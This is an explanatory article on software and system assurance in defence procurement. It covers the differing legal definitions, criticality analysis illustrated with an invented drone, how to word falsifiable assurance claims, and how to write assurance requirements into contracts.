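# Software assurance in defence procurement and how system assurance cases are built

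## What software assurance is and why defence buyers ask for it

Software assurance is the degree of confidence that software does what it is meant to do and contains no vulnerabilities, whether planted or accidental. Engineers also use the term for the work that justifies this confidence. System assurance is the same kind of justified confidence in a whole system of hardware, firmware (software stored in a device's chips) and software. Armed forces ask their suppliers for both. A widely recommended way to show that the confidence is justified is an assurance case, which consists of a top-level claim about the system, the argument for it, and the evidence and assumptions that support the argument.

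The US Congress gave software assurance this meaning in law in 2013, in a provision now in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*. The definition is too demanding if read literally. *Engineering for System Assurance* (2008), a guidebook from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, a trade body), concedes that freedom from exploitable vulnerabilities is usually out of reach. It tells programmes to reduce the likelihood and impact of vulnerabilities to an acceptable level instead. The acceptable level depends on the system and on who is likely to attack it.

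### Software that the buyer did not write

Croll (2006), in *Engineering Practices for System Assurance*, noted that the software in a defence system is usually assembled from subsystems from many sources. Upgraded systems carry much old code, development often runs across several companies and countries, and the buyer may be unable to tell which country a component comes from. Inspection can only partly make up for this, because commercial vendors often restrict the customer's rights to technical data. Brown and Hurt (2017), in *Engineering Software Assurance into Weapons Systems During the DoD Acquisition Life Cycle*, warned that such restrictions may make it difficult or even impossible for a programme to validate its security assumptions.

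The buyer must also expect attack. Croll's list of threat agents runs from nation-states and terrorists to criminals and rogue developers. Some work through the supply chain to plant a back door (a hidden way in) or a logic bomb (code that does harm when a chosen condition arises). Others never touch the product before delivery, but find an unintentional programming mistake and exploit it remotely. NDIA adds insiders, physical attack and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Attackers also have plenty of time to work on military systems. Brown and Hurt quote a 2017 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense. The task force observed that system configurations typically stay unchanged for very long periods, and that suppliers had developed almost all the weapons then in service without formal protection plans.

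Market pressure had not solved this. Croll summarised the discussion at a summit held by the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, where participants complained that vendors would not build secure software until customers made it worthwhile. One entry about commercial products reads, "we sign a waiver assuming all risk and liability". A buyer who has signed such a waiver has little recourse afterwards, so they need to ask for grounds for confidence before the purchase.

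### Why acceptance testing falls short

In an acceptance test, the buyer tries each required function and accepts the product if it performs. This works well for a requirement such as "the radio transmits on these frequencies", but badly for security. In *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a research institute that serves the Department), Wheeler (2018) writes that this is because security properties, like safety properties, are generally emergent and negative.

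An emergent property arises from all of a system's components together, their interactions and the environment in which they run. NDIA gives the example of a system that controls a hazardous process and has an anti-tamper mechanism that destroys a component when somebody interferes with it. Each part can pass its own tests, but once they are combined, tampering switches off control of the hazardous process. The fix is to make the mechanism allow a safe shutdown, but engineers who look at the parts one at a time won't think of it. Croll (2007), in *Engineering for System Assurance*, made the general point that engineers cannot easily infer the assurance of a system from information about its components.

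A negative property is a claim that the system never does something, such as release a classified file to a user without clearance. A test can show that the system behaved properly in one situation, but the claim covers all situations, and there are too many to try. Even a small function that takes two 64-bit numbers and has no memory of earlier inputs has 2^128 possible inputs, roughly 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

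Testers who sample inputs from ordinary use can estimate how often the system will fail in ordinary use, but not how often it will fail under attack. An attacker searches for the rare input that breaks the system and then sends it repeatedly, so a fault that an ordinary user would meet once in a century can be fatal on the first day of a war.

Testing is still useful. Brown and Hurt note that reviewers with analysis tools find some flaws more readily, tests on running software find others, and only manual analysis finds certain vulnerabilities. The buyer therefore has several kinds of partial evidence and needs a way to judge them as a whole. Wheeler rejects using a checklist for this because a list does not show how the issues affect one another, does not guarantee that it covers everything, and soon grows too long for anyone to set priorities.

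### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case puts the missing connections in writing. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. NDIA offers as a sample "unauthorized users cannot gain control over the system", and divides it into subclaims about physical access, the network, the supply chain and social engineering. The network subclaim might run as follows, with an invented argument and invented evidence:

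- Claim: unauthorised users cannot gain control of the system through the network.
- Argument: every command from the network must pass one login check, the check rejects anyone without valid credentials, and no other route leads to the controls.
- Evidence: an analysis of the login code, a scan of the installed system for other open connections, and the report of a team that tried to break in.

Even in three lines, this form helps a reviewer. The scan is evidence for "no other route", so the reviewer can ask whether it covered the maintenance port. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that legitimate users keep their passwords to themselves. A proper case would include that assumption, with a reason to believe it and someone responsible for checking that it stays true.

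*Evidence of Assurance*, from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compares a security case with a legal one. Persuasive argument plays a major role, but its credibility ultimately rests on the evidence. Wheeler says that having an assurance case does not guarantee adequate security, and that people may disagree about whether a given case is good enough. He claims only that the case lets them see what they disagree about.

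In software assurance, a weakness is a type of flaw that can cause harm, such as a failure to check the length of incoming data. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a given system. For example, the check may be missing from a radio's message handler, and anyone within range can send the radio a message. The same missing check in code that no outside data reaches is still a weakness, and it may become a vulnerability when a later upgrade connects that code to a network. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of flaw, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of vulnerabilities found in particular products. Brown and Hurt advise programmes to record CWE and CVE numbers in their problem reports wherever they apply.

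### Who decides what

The programme manager runs the purchase and, under the acquisition policy that Brown and Hurt describe, is responsible for the system's cybersecurity from the earliest exploratory phase to disposal. In practice, the programme manager decides how much money and time assurance gets, what to ask for in the invitation to bidders, and which countermeasures to pay for. A program protection plan records the functions on which the mission depends, the threats to them and the countermeasures.

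The systems engineer turns the buyer's concerns into requirements and claims, and plans how the programme will support them. According to NDIA, this plan must justify choices such as the programming language, the trusted sources and the evidence to collect, all of which compete with cost and schedule. The supplier designs and writes the software, decides how to repair or contain flaws, and produces much of the evidence. *Achieving DoD Software Assurance (SwA)* (Hurt, 2017) recommends that the government confirm, at an early review, that the contractor's engineering plan covers tools, training and a method for repairing vulnerabilities.

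Software assurance needs an independent assessor because a supplier that grades its own work has an interest in the result. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025), this "control assessor" makes their own comprehensive assessment. The Army also wants evidence of the assurance work in the system's authorisation record. A programme that cannot do the work must file a justification that covers cost and the effect on the mission.

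The authorising official comes last, accepting the remaining risk and permitting the system to operate. The Army policy directs these officials to weigh software assurance risks in the overall decision, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov (2025). This puts the official in an awkward position, because the design is already fixed and the programme manager's decisions years before have determined much of what the official can accept or refuse. Brown and Hurt point out that a programme at this stage has little room to deal with vulnerabilities without a dramatic effect on cost, schedule or performance.

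### From British safety cases to American law

The assurance case began as a safety case, which argues that a system is safe. British industry did much to establish the form. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, the British government required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases to a regulator. The Ministry of Defence also required them from its contractors under Defence Standard 00-56, and a British project called SafSec worked on combining safety and security in one argument. NDIA later referred American engineers to both the standard and SafSec. Security changed the problem because safety engineers can often work from failure rates, which don't exist for an adversary.

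In July 2003, according to Croll, a US assistant secretary of defense set up a Software Assurance Initiative. On 23 December 2004 the Department of Defense added a "tiger team", a small group of specialists, and gave it 90 days to write a strategy. Senior officials approved the strategy on 2 May 2005, according to the Department's *System Assurance Working Group* page. In 2006 the working group that carried it forward widened its scope from software to whole systems.

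The strategy called for research with industry, better ways to discover vulnerabilities, and engineering processes that would identify and isolate critical components. Its guiding principles were cautious because the team worried that heavy demands might lose the Department its access to commercial software, slow deployment or drive firms out of defence work. The team also wanted to keep the burden on programmes small. Those worries persist today. There was also little agreed practice to impose at the time. An NDIA summit found no consensus on the definition of the problem, its size or a set of best practices.

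The Department of Homeland Security ran a parallel programme for government and industry at large. Croll lists its guides, which covered the knowledge a software workforce needs, secure development, and software purchasing. By November 2009, Joe Jarzombek was directing the programme within the National Cyber Security Division. *Collaboratively Advancing Strategies to Mitigate Software Supply Chain Risks* (Jarzombek, 2009) advertised its regular forums and working groups. The two efforts shared people, including Croll, who was industry co-chair of the NDIA committee and led a working group of the Homeland Security forum.

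*Engineering for System Assurance*, a defence guidebook for programme managers and systems engineers, reached version 1.0 in October 2008, after a six-month revision in which the editors worked through 1,479 comments. For each process in a system's life, from requirements to disposal, it explains what to do and what to add to the assurance case. It treats the case as something that the supplier delivers with the system and that somebody then maintains, and it notes that some programmes neglect this maintenance and may invalidate the case. But the book was only guidance, so a programme manager short of money could choose not to follow it.

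Congress then began to legislate through the annual defence authorisation acts. Section 932 of the act for fiscal 2011 required a strategy, by 1 October 2011, for assuring the software of critical information systems and weapon systems. The strategy had to cover contracts, milestone reviews, testing and the repair of older systems, and to state which risks the Department would accept for lack of funds. Section 933 of the act for fiscal 2013 directed the Department to require automated vulnerability analysis tools throughout a system's life and to write the resulting repairs into contract requirements. It also required a briefing on how the Department might hold contractors liable for defects, a liability that buyers had been waiving.

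Tools and people who can use them are expensive for any one programme, so Section 937 of the act for fiscal 2014 required the Department to federate its existing capabilities. The resulting Joint Federated Assurance Center reached initial operating capability in 2016. Programme managers can go to it for experts, test facilities, help with contract requirements and licences for analysis tools. Hurt's chart lists the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy among its participants.

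One of the Center's early products was a list of 63 gaps in the Department's ability to plan and carry out software assurance. Its software working group identified the gaps in July 2016, thirteen years after the initiative began. Hurt gives three examples: system requirements lacked assurance requirements, programme managers lacked training, and there was no definitive contract language. The list comes from insiders who had reason to ask for more resources, but these gaps are basic, and they suggest that strategies and statutes called for much more than programme offices could do.

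Congress made the Center permanent on 23 December 2024, when it repealed section 937 and replaced it with the U.S. Code's *Joint Federated Assurance Center* section. The Center now sits in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who chairs its steering group jointly with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The Center's duties include maturing "evidence based assurance methods" and writing guides for evaluators, programme offices and industry. The current rule for programmes is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the present administration's name for the Department of Defense. Since 8 September 2026, it has required machine-readable evidence for all software that operates on the Department's networks and systems.

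## Defining what trustworthy means for a particular system

*Trustworthiness and Assurance* (McEvilley and Winstead, 2023), by two engineers at the research company MITRE, quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann on the difference between trusted and trustworthy systems. People may trust a system because they are naive or have no alternative, but it is trustworthy only if it is worthy of trust "with respect to whatever critical requirements are in effect". The term therefore has no definite meaning for a particular system until somebody writes down those requirements.

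The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes the same approach in Special Publication 800-160, its guide to engineering secure systems. In the passages that Wheeler quotes, engineers derive claims from the system's security objectives and then use an assurance case to show that the system satisfies them. Each programme decides what its claims are. Other official texts provide a ready-made definition of "trustworthy", but their definitions differ.

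### What each official wording changes

Under the 2013 statute, software should function as intended and be "free of vulnerabilities". The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the most sensitive US government systems, used nearly the same wording in the version of its glossary (CNSS Instruction 4009) that Wheeler quotes. Neither text makes an exception for undiscovered flaws.

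In October 2017 Hurt, an official in the Department of Defense's systems engineering office, presented a version of the statutory definition at a conference, with two additions in brackets. Software should function as intended "(and only as intended)" and be free of "(known)" vulnerabilities. The first addition makes the definition stricter, since any extra behaviour becomes a failure whether or not anybody can exploit it, but the second makes it looser by excusing the supplier from undiscovered flaws. The additions were evidently not settled policy, since the article that Brown and Hurt published a week later used the statutory wording.

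The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), better known as Instruction 5200.44, includes both additions in its definition of "assurance", which covers whole systems and their supply chains. Its definition of "software assurance" includes "known" but not "only as intended". The Department gives no reason for the difference, but it matters in a contract because a supplier who promises software assurance in this sense has not promised that the software has no hidden functions. The Department of War's 2026 instruction on software does not settle the question, because its glossary does not define "software assurance".

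NDIA's 2008 guidebook defines system assurance as "justified confidence" that the system functions as intended and is free of "exploitable" vulnerabilities. Under this definition, a system may contain flaws that no attacker can reach, but an exploitable flaw counts against it even if nobody has found it yet. Because the confidence must be justified, the buyer also needs evidence for it.

The Trustworthy Software Initiative, a British government-backed programme of the 2010s, started from a wider idea of trustworthiness and divided it into five facets. Safety means operating without causing harm, reliability means delivering the specified service, availability means delivering that service when it is needed, resilience means recovering from disruption, and security means withstanding attack. The British Standards Institution published a specification based on this work, PAS 754, in 2014 and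 a full standard, BS 10754-1, in 2018. A buyer who works through the facets is less likely to forget one, but still has to decide how much of each the system needs.

### One program against all the definitions

Consider again the radio program that fails to check the length of incoming messages, and suppose anyone within range could use this flaw to crash the radio. Nobody has noticed the flaw, and the supplier found no match when it checked the program against the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A developer also left in a diagnostic command that the manual does not mention. The command prints a log to a connector inside the sealed case, and for simplicity we assume the log is useless to an attacker.

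| Wording | Undiscovered flaw | Undocumented command | Does the program meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 statute and CNSS glossary | Violates "free of vulnerabilities" | Permitted | No |
| 2017 conference version | Excused by "known" | Violates "only as intended" | No |
| 2024 instruction, "software assurance" | Excused by "known" | Permitted | Yes |
| 2024 instruction, "assurance" | Excused by "known" | Violates "only as intended" | No |
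| 2008 guidebook | Violates "exploitable", since attackers can reach it | Permitted | No |
| NIST trustworthiness | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims | No verdict until the programme states its claims |
| British five facets | Fails on security and availability | Depends on the specification | No |

Most of these are, strictly, definitions of confidence, so the table shows whether the buyer's belief would be true. The program meets only the Department's current definition of software assurance. Even that is open to doubt, because a radio that strangers can crash arguably does not function as intended. The answer depends on whether the written requirements include operation under attack or cover only ordinary use. Whose intention counts is also unclear, since the developer meant the diagnostic command to be there and the buyer did not. A procurement programme can remove both doubts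 by tying "intended" to its own written requirements.

There is still a good case for limiting the requirement to "known" vulnerabilities, because a supplier can show that the entries in a catalogue do not apply to its product, but nobody can show the absence of every possible flaw. A public catalogue also lets outsiders see which flaws the supplier could have looked for but didn't. In practice, officials may not require the supplier to rule out the full catalogue. The Department of Defense's *Suggested Language to Incorporate*, a working paper on software assurance in contracts, treats software as free of vulnerabilities if the CVE and CWE entries most dangerous to the mission are absent and the software runs with the fewest privileges that its task allows.

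A supplier can meet a requirement for "no known vulnerabilities" by never searching for any. Software that meets the requirement one day can also fail it the next, without having changed, because someone has added an entry to a vulnerability database. A buyer who uses the word "known" should therefore specify who must search, by what methods and up to what date.

### Criticality analysis

No programme has the resources to examine every component equally closely. Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44 therefore requires a criticality analysis, in which systems engineers identify the functions that a mission depends on and the components that could make those functions fail. The department applies the instruction to national security systems, to systems it rates "high impact" for confidentiality, integrity or availability, and to others that senior officials consider critical to military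 or intelligence missions. Each critical component must have assurance consistent with the system's criticality and the component's role in it.

The method comes from an older paper, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Systems and Networks (TSN) Analysis* (2014). It has four levels, according to what a failure would do to the mission:

- Level I: total mission failure.
- Level II: significant or unacceptable degradation.
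- Level III: partial, acceptable degradation.
- Level IV: little or no effect.

In outline, the engineers proceed as follows:

1. List the system's missions and rank them. Training and reporting may matter less than the core mission.
2. Find the functions whose corruption or loss would probably make a mission fail.
3. Trace those functions to the hardware, firmware and software that perform them, concentrating on parts that contain logic, and assign levels.
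4. Find anything that protects a critical function or has unmediated access to one, meaning an open channel with no check on it. A function with such access gets the same level as the function it can reach.
5. Give the same level to whatever a critical function depends on, such as a software library, and look for data that the system needs at start-up.
6. Identify the supplier of each critical component.

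A first criticality analysis may take only a few days and rely mostly on expert opinion. The engineers repeat it before each major technical review, because a design change can add or remove critical components. They also record why they left a component off the list, so that a later reviewer can challenge the decision. NIST's *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, a civil counterpart, ranks programmes, systems and components by their importance to the mission and the risk their failure presents.

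### A drone's navigation unit and its maintenance display

*Systems Engineering Requirements Analysis and Trade-off for Trusted Systems and Networks* (Reed and Popick, 2013) includes a training exercise about an unmanned aircraft that tracks enemy ships and passes their positions to a strike aircraft. A smaller, invented drone with the same job shows how the levels work.

The drone's navigation unit works out the drone's position from satellite signals and motion sensors. The drone uses that position to calculate each ship's, so an error sends the strike aircraft to the wrong patch of sea. The navigation unit therefore gets Level I. Technicians plug in the maintenance display after the drone lands to read engine hours and fault codes. If it breaks, they borrow another, so it starts at Level IV. NDIA's alternative scale ranks systems by how long users can tolerate losing them. It would put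 the two in the same order, because users could tolerate losing the navigation unit for seconds and the display for days.

Then the engineers look at access. Technicians also use the display to load new software into the navigation unit, and nothing on the drone checks what comes down the cable. This gives the display unmediated access to a Level I function, so it becomes Level I too. The programme can either pay for Level I assurance of a maintenance display or change the design. The engineers could add a small gateway that lets fault codes out, and lets software in only if it carries the manufacturer's valid digital signature. The gateway would be Level I because it protects a critical function, but it would be much easier to check than the larger display, which would drop back to Level IV.

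The same technology can get a different level in another system. In its training page *Critical Function/Component Risk Assessment*, the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) rates the chip used for an aircraft's satellite-guided weapons at only Level III, because the aircraft can still use weapons with other guidance, an alternative the drone lacks.

### From a level to a countermeasure

For Level I and Level II components, the programme next estimates risk. The criticality level determines the consequence, and the likelihood comes from a threat assessment and a vulnerability assessment. The Defense Intelligence Agency can assess the threat from particular suppliers. Where a programme has no threat information, the Department of Defense's method paper advises it to assume a medium or high threat, because countermeasures may be prohibitively expensive by the time it learns of a threat.

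To score vulnerability, Reed and Popick use yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer runs analysis tools and controls access to the development environment. They convert the share of "no" answers into a score from 1 to 5. If the drone's navigation software gets five "no" answers to their fourteen software questions, the share is 36 per cent, which is in the 25 to 75 per cent band and scores 3. If the programme also assumes a high threat, with a score of 4, the method paper allows it either to average the two scores, giving 3.5, or to take the higher, giving 4. A Level I component has a consequence score of 5, so taking the higher score puts the risk near the top corner of the chart.

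These scores are crude because every question has the same weight, so a missing log counts as much as an unguarded development network, and averaging can hide a bad score behind a good one. The method paper also treats a larger number of identified vulnerabilities as a higher risk, so a programme can appear riskier because it searched more thoroughly. In 2014 the Department conceded that techniques for estimating unknown vulnerabilities were "just beginning to emerge". The scores are useful for deciding what to examine first, but they do not measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

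The programme then chooses countermeasures that prevent attacks, detect them and respond to them, and names a person responsible for each countermeasure. On the drone, the gateway prevents tampering. The navigation unit can detect forged satellite signals by comparing them with readings from its motion sensors, and respond by ignoring the signals and flying the drone home. In DAU's aircraft example, the programme buys the Level I targeting chip from a trusted foundry and a backup for the Level II radar processor from a different supplier. It does nothing about the Level III guidance chip. The engineers then estimate the risk again to check whether the countermeasures are sufficient.

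### Choosing the attacker and the level of assurance

A component that is secure against a thief may not be secure against a foreign intelligence service. Wheeler therefore wants the security requirements to identify the assets the system must protect and the threat actors it must resist. A system needs much more work if it must directly withstand a nation state. The programme must decide separately whether to defend against insiders among the developers or users. The drone's navigation unit will fly near a hostile navy, so its designers must assume an attacker who can forge satellite signals and perhaps plant a component. The worst realistic threat to the display may be a careless technician, provided that the gateway works.

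NDIA distinguishes two levels of assurance. A high-assurance element comes with compelling evidence that it satisfies its critical properties and that no software defect would interfere with them. Developers often need mathematical proof as well as extensive testing to show this. For medium assurance, they must design the element to meet its critical properties and make a significant effort to find and fix failures, but the evidence can be weaker. Instruction 5200.44 has no table that converts criticality levels into assurance levels, so the programme must choose the level and justify its choice. It would be reasonable to require high assurance for the navigation unit's position calculation and for the gateway, and medium assurance for the drone's less critical software.

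Some components do not need their own argument. In *Concepts for Assurance of Adequately Secure and Resilient Systems*, Winstead (2024) prefers checklists where they are adequate, because they make authorisation more predictable. He considers a checklist adequate for established technology with a simple design and limited consequences of failure, such as the display. He considers argued claims necessary for novel or complex systems and for those whose failure would be severe. Many weapon systems fall into that group, but a programme can mix the approaches and reserve the expensive work of arguing claims for the components that need it.

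### Wording a claim that can turn out to be false

The programme can now write its top-level claim, which engineers later divide into subclaims. A claim has to be true or false, so NDIA does not accept an action as a claim. "The supplier will test the navigation software" describes an action, which the supplier can complete even if the software fails. "The navigation unit is trustworthy" is a statement, but no observation would refute it.

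McEvilley and Winstead take their definition of a claim from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. In simplified form, a claim needs a clearly defined property and a limit on its value, a limit on the uncertainty, a period during which it applies, and the conditions under which it holds. For the drone, that might give:

- Claim: from take-off to landing, nobody outside the mission crew can make the navigation unit report a position more than 200 metres from the true one for longer than five seconds without setting off an alarm.
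- Conditions: the attacker may jam or forge satellite signals, and may have tampered with the maintenance display, but has not opened the navigation unit's case.
- Level of assurance: high.

If a test team shifts the reported position by 300 metres for ten seconds without triggering an alarm, it has refuted this claim. The 200 metres should come from the mission, for example from how far off a report can be before the strike aircraft fails to find the ship. A numerical limit on uncertainty would be harder to justify because nobody has a failure rate for an adversary, so the claim uses the label "high" instead. The condition about the case is an assumption that somebody must check, perhaps by inspecting its seals before each flight.

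Wheeler's top-level claim is that the system is "adequately secure against moderate threats". The claim is short enough for everyone to remember, but reviewers cannot show that it is false until the programme defines "adequately" and "moderate". Wheeler's pattern defines much of this at lower levels, by identifying the security requirements and threat actors, so a programme that copied only the top-level claim would have a claim that reviewers could not test.

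Even when a claim is precise, McEvilley and Winstead allow for three outcomes: the evidence shows that the system achieves the claim, shows that it does not, or is too weak to support either conclusion. If a navigation unit has survived a week of attacks by a junior team, the evidence is probably too weak, although programme managers in a hurry will be tempted to conclude that the unit achieves the claim.

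### Whether safety belongs in the same definition

The assurance claim for the drone is about security, but a false position could also steer the drone into an airliner. The criticality levels do not reflect this danger well, because they measure harm to the mission. A circuit that only keeps the drone away from civilian aircraft might get a low level, although its failure could kill hundreds of people.

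McEvilley and Winstead propose treating safety and security together. They start from a standard definition of safety, the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. They then widen it to cover every kind of asset, as well as behaviour that breaks the rules on what the system may do. This makes safety a special case of security, since human life is one of the assets that can be lost. Engineers can then work from a single list of unacceptable outcomes, which makes them more likely to notice conflicts, such as an anti-tamper mechanism that shuts down the control of a hazardous process. The British facets also list safety and security together.

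NDIA left safety out of its guidebook because other standards already covered it. That reason is administrative, and NDIA itself warns that an intelligent adversary may be able to subvert a system's safety through its weak security. A better argument for separating the two is that random failures and attacks require different calculations. Suppose a drone carries two identical flight computers, and each fails at random on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on only one flight in a million. But an attacker who finds a flaw in one computer has found it in both, so the spare may add no protection. The Department of Defense's method paper therefore recommends considering two different processors, despite the extra cost. It also notes that engineers who borrow fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes) from safety work must add causes that safety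 analysts do not usually consider, such as a stolen design or a part swapped on its way to the factory.

This is a good reason to keep the two analyses separate, but the programme can still use a single definition. It can agree on one list of outcomes that it will not accept, then have safety engineers calculate the random failures while security engineers look for attacks. Reed and Popick already encourage some of this by advising engineers to start a criticality analysis from existing work on flight-critical and safety-critical functions. On the drone, that would bring the collision-avoidance circuit to the security engineers' attention, regardless of its effect on the mission.

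## Putting assurance requirements into the contract

Suppliers work to their contracts, so a programme that wants evidence for its claims has to require it in the contract. The best time to do this is before it chooses a supplier, while bidders are still competing. Afterwards it can add requirements only if the contractor agrees, and the contractor no longer has a rival to keep the price down. *Incorporating Software Assurance into Department of Defense Acquisition Contracts* (Department of Defense, 2017), a working paper of sample wording, warns that late additions can be disruptive and costly, where the first version, from 2016, said that they will be.

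Some evidence is hard to get later, however much the buyer pays. If the contractor kept no record of which tools it ran on which version of the drone's navigation software, nobody can reconstruct that record after three years.

Woody and Bandor (2026), in *Acquisition Software Management Planning (SMP) Is Critical to Mission Success*, report that requirements typically cover software's functions completely, but their coverage of qualities such as security and reliability is too often incomplete. Engineers on one programme assumed that software had no reliability problems because it does not wear out, so they ignored it when analysing which parts were critical to safety. Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) does not make up for missing assurance requirements, because it certifies the contractor's own networks and not the software it sells.

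### Section 933 and the program protection plan

Section 933 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 gives programme offices a legal basis for putting assurance requirements into contracts. It calls for automated vulnerability analysis tools throughout a system's life. *The 2013 Defense Authorization Act and Static Analysis*, a blog post by GrammaTech, which sells such tools, quotes the phases as development, operational testing, operations and sustainment, and retirement. Programmes must also rank the vulnerabilities they find, decide how to deal with them, put those decisions into contract requirements and consider them when choosing between bidders.

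The law binds the Department, so a contractor has to scan its code only if its contract includes the requirement. The program protection plan connects the law to the contract. The Department's 2011 outline for these plans, which is older than the statute, already had a table where a programme lists software assurance activities such as code inspection, static analysis (examining code without running it) and penetration testing (trying to break in). The 2017 paper uses this table as its guide to what contracts should request. According to Lanford's *DoD Software Modernization and the Program Protection Plan* (2023), a later rule, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.83, requires programmes to use software assurance in proportion to their technology and mission. The contractor responds to the government's plan with its own implementation plan, and Woody and Bandor advise programmes to map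 the requirements between the two plans and then monitor the work.

### Where the wording goes

The government invites bids with a request for proposals, which traditionally has lettered sections. Under the DFARS, the Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, the office that needs the system must supply the statement of work and the inspection and acceptance requirements. Contracting officers therefore depend on the programme's engineers for this wording.

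Section C describes the work. The Department's samples, which it tells programmes to adapt and not to copy, include these requirements in paraphrase:

- The contractor checks its code with at least two different commercial static analysis tools, and its automated tests execute at least 90 per cent of the statements in custom code.
- The government supplies a list of the most important CWE weaknesses. All delivered software must be free of them, and the contractor repairs any that turn up within a set number of days at its own expense.
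- The same requirements apply to subcontractors and to reused code, including open-source code.

The Department asks for two tools because each detects flaws in a different way. The 90 per cent figure is limited evidence because tests can execute defective code without running it in the precise way that would expose the defect. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), an expert committee's study, found that deployed software often has such defects. It also found that statements of work heavily emphasised producing documents and running tests. Those that called for static analysis did not always make clear which errors the contractor had to fix. A ranked list in the contract would specify them.

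Many contracts cover only an addition to an existing program. For these, the Department recommends analysing all the code but requiring the contractor to repair only the newly written part. The programme manager then at least learns what risks the old code carries.

Section L lists what bidders must submit, and Section M sets out how the government will grade it. Each item in one needs a counterpart in the other, or bidders will spend effort on something that earns no marks. In the Department's sample, bidders analyse a piece of government code, which the government has already scanned for comparison. Their report can earn 100 points before bonuses, including 20 for the correct name and format and up to 60 for listing many different types of weakness. Bidders lose no points for false alarms, so the scheme favours those whose tools report the most flaws, real or not. A programme could instead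 plant some known flaws in the code and deduct points for reported flaws that are not there.

The contract data requirements list names the documents the contractor must hand over. The Department's example has five: a software assurance evaluation report, an assurance case, a vulnerability assessment, a security test plan and a security test report. The example includes a template for the evaluation report, but lists the assurance case under a generic format for technical reports. A programme that copied this entry could receive a very thin case and have no grounds for rejecting it. The entry should at least include the top-level claim, the evidence the case must cover, the dates for updates and the office that will review it.

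The Department proposes a separate acceptance milestone between the critical design review and the review that clears the system for testing. The government must first sort weaknesses into those that must be absent, those the contractor should remove, those the contractor can remove, and those the government accepts. To enter the milestone, the contractor submits a report listing every CWE weakness in the software and what it has decided about each. The government then checks that the weaknesses prohibited by the contract are absent. If any remain, the milestone stays open while the contractor repairs the software and resubmits it.

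### Paying for assurance

Some contracts offer an award fee, an extra payment for good performance. The Department's sample reserves part of this fee for proving that the software contains none of 25 listed weaknesses. If that part is worth $500,000, eliminating the top five weaknesses earns nothing, the top ten $100,000, the top fifteen $200,000, the top twenty $300,000, and all 25 the full amount. The last five are worth $200,000, more than any other group of five, although they rank lowest. The scheme makes sense only if removing the top five is also a condition of acceptance.

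Such incentives appear to be rare. The National Academies found that defence contracting rewards timely delivery and performance, with no meaningful, measurable incentives for assurance. Committee members from the defence industry, and experts who briefed the committee, indicated that vulnerabilities would have no perceptible effect on a contractor's market position. The committee admits that hard data are scarce, so this finding rests mostly on informed testimony. The buyer's incentives are weak too, because officers rotate between posts and the programme manager who starts a project has often moved on several times by the time it delivers.

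A contract can reward contractors with faster reviews as well as money. Google wanted its teams to stop writing their own slightly different access controls, so its security team built a common library. Teams get faster security reviews if automated checks confirm that they use the library correctly. Teams that don't use it face additional reviews and release their products later, and their engineers can lose bonuses as a result. A defence programme could likewise offer shorter reviews to contractors that reuse components it has already assessed.

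### Practices, outcomes or a delivered case

A contract can name the practices that the supplier must follow, set an outcome that the software must achieve, or require an assurance case. For the drone's navigation unit, the three might look like this:

| Approach | Requirement | What the buyer checks | How a weak product could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named practices | Run two static analysis tools on all code | Tool reports | The tools miss a flaw in the design |
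| Measurable outcome | No outsider can shift the reported position by more than 200 metres for longer than five seconds without an alarm | Results of attack tests | The testers never try the input that works |
| Assurance case | Deliver an argument, with evidence, that the outcome holds | The argument and its evidence | The argument has a gap that reviewers miss |

Requirements to follow particular development practices are the easiest to price and check. The National Academies want the Department to base software security on one set of practices, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, partly because commercial firms already use it. A government-wide rule used to require suppliers of commercial software to attest that they followed some of these practices, but the White House budget office withdrew it in January 2026 and left the choice to each agency. A programme that wants its supplier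 to follow the framework should therefore write it into the contract.

The committee is more doubtful about outcomes. It argues that a specification cannot reflect security assurance, because assurance is not a function of the system. This is too strong, since a specification could include the 200-metre claim and a test could refute it. But passing the test would not establish the claim. The buyer would still need a reason to believe that the untested cases are safe, which an assurance case is supposed to provide.

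British defence procurement moved from the first approach to the third. In the 1990s the Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-critical software, 00-55, prescribed techniques that included formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour. In 2004 the ministry replaced it with a new issue of Defence Standard 00-56 (now written 00-056), which set goals and let contractors propose how to meet them. Under Issue 4, from 2007, the contractor had to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system was safe for a given use in a given environment. The contractor also had to keep the case up to date and report on it at agreed points. This approach gives contractors more freedom to choose their methods but requires them to show that those methods are good enough. The ministry has since revised the standard, with Issue 7 in 2017, so a contract should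 name the issue that applies.

NDIA's 2008 guidebook has a similar rule for American programmes: the supplier delivers the assurance case with the system. The contract also has to fund maintenance of the case after delivery and name who will do it.

The National Academies warn that if acceptance of a delivered assurance case depends on human judgement, the process may turn into something like a court case, with advocates, expert witnesses and an unpredictable outcome. Contractors would find such a contract hard to price. The National Academies recommend research and small pilots before wider use, and prefer evidence that tools can produce and check automatically. They would reserve hand-written arguments for a system's overall design, which seldom changes. But they also suggest using an assurance case to hold contractors accountable under flexible agreements that drop many of the usual rules.

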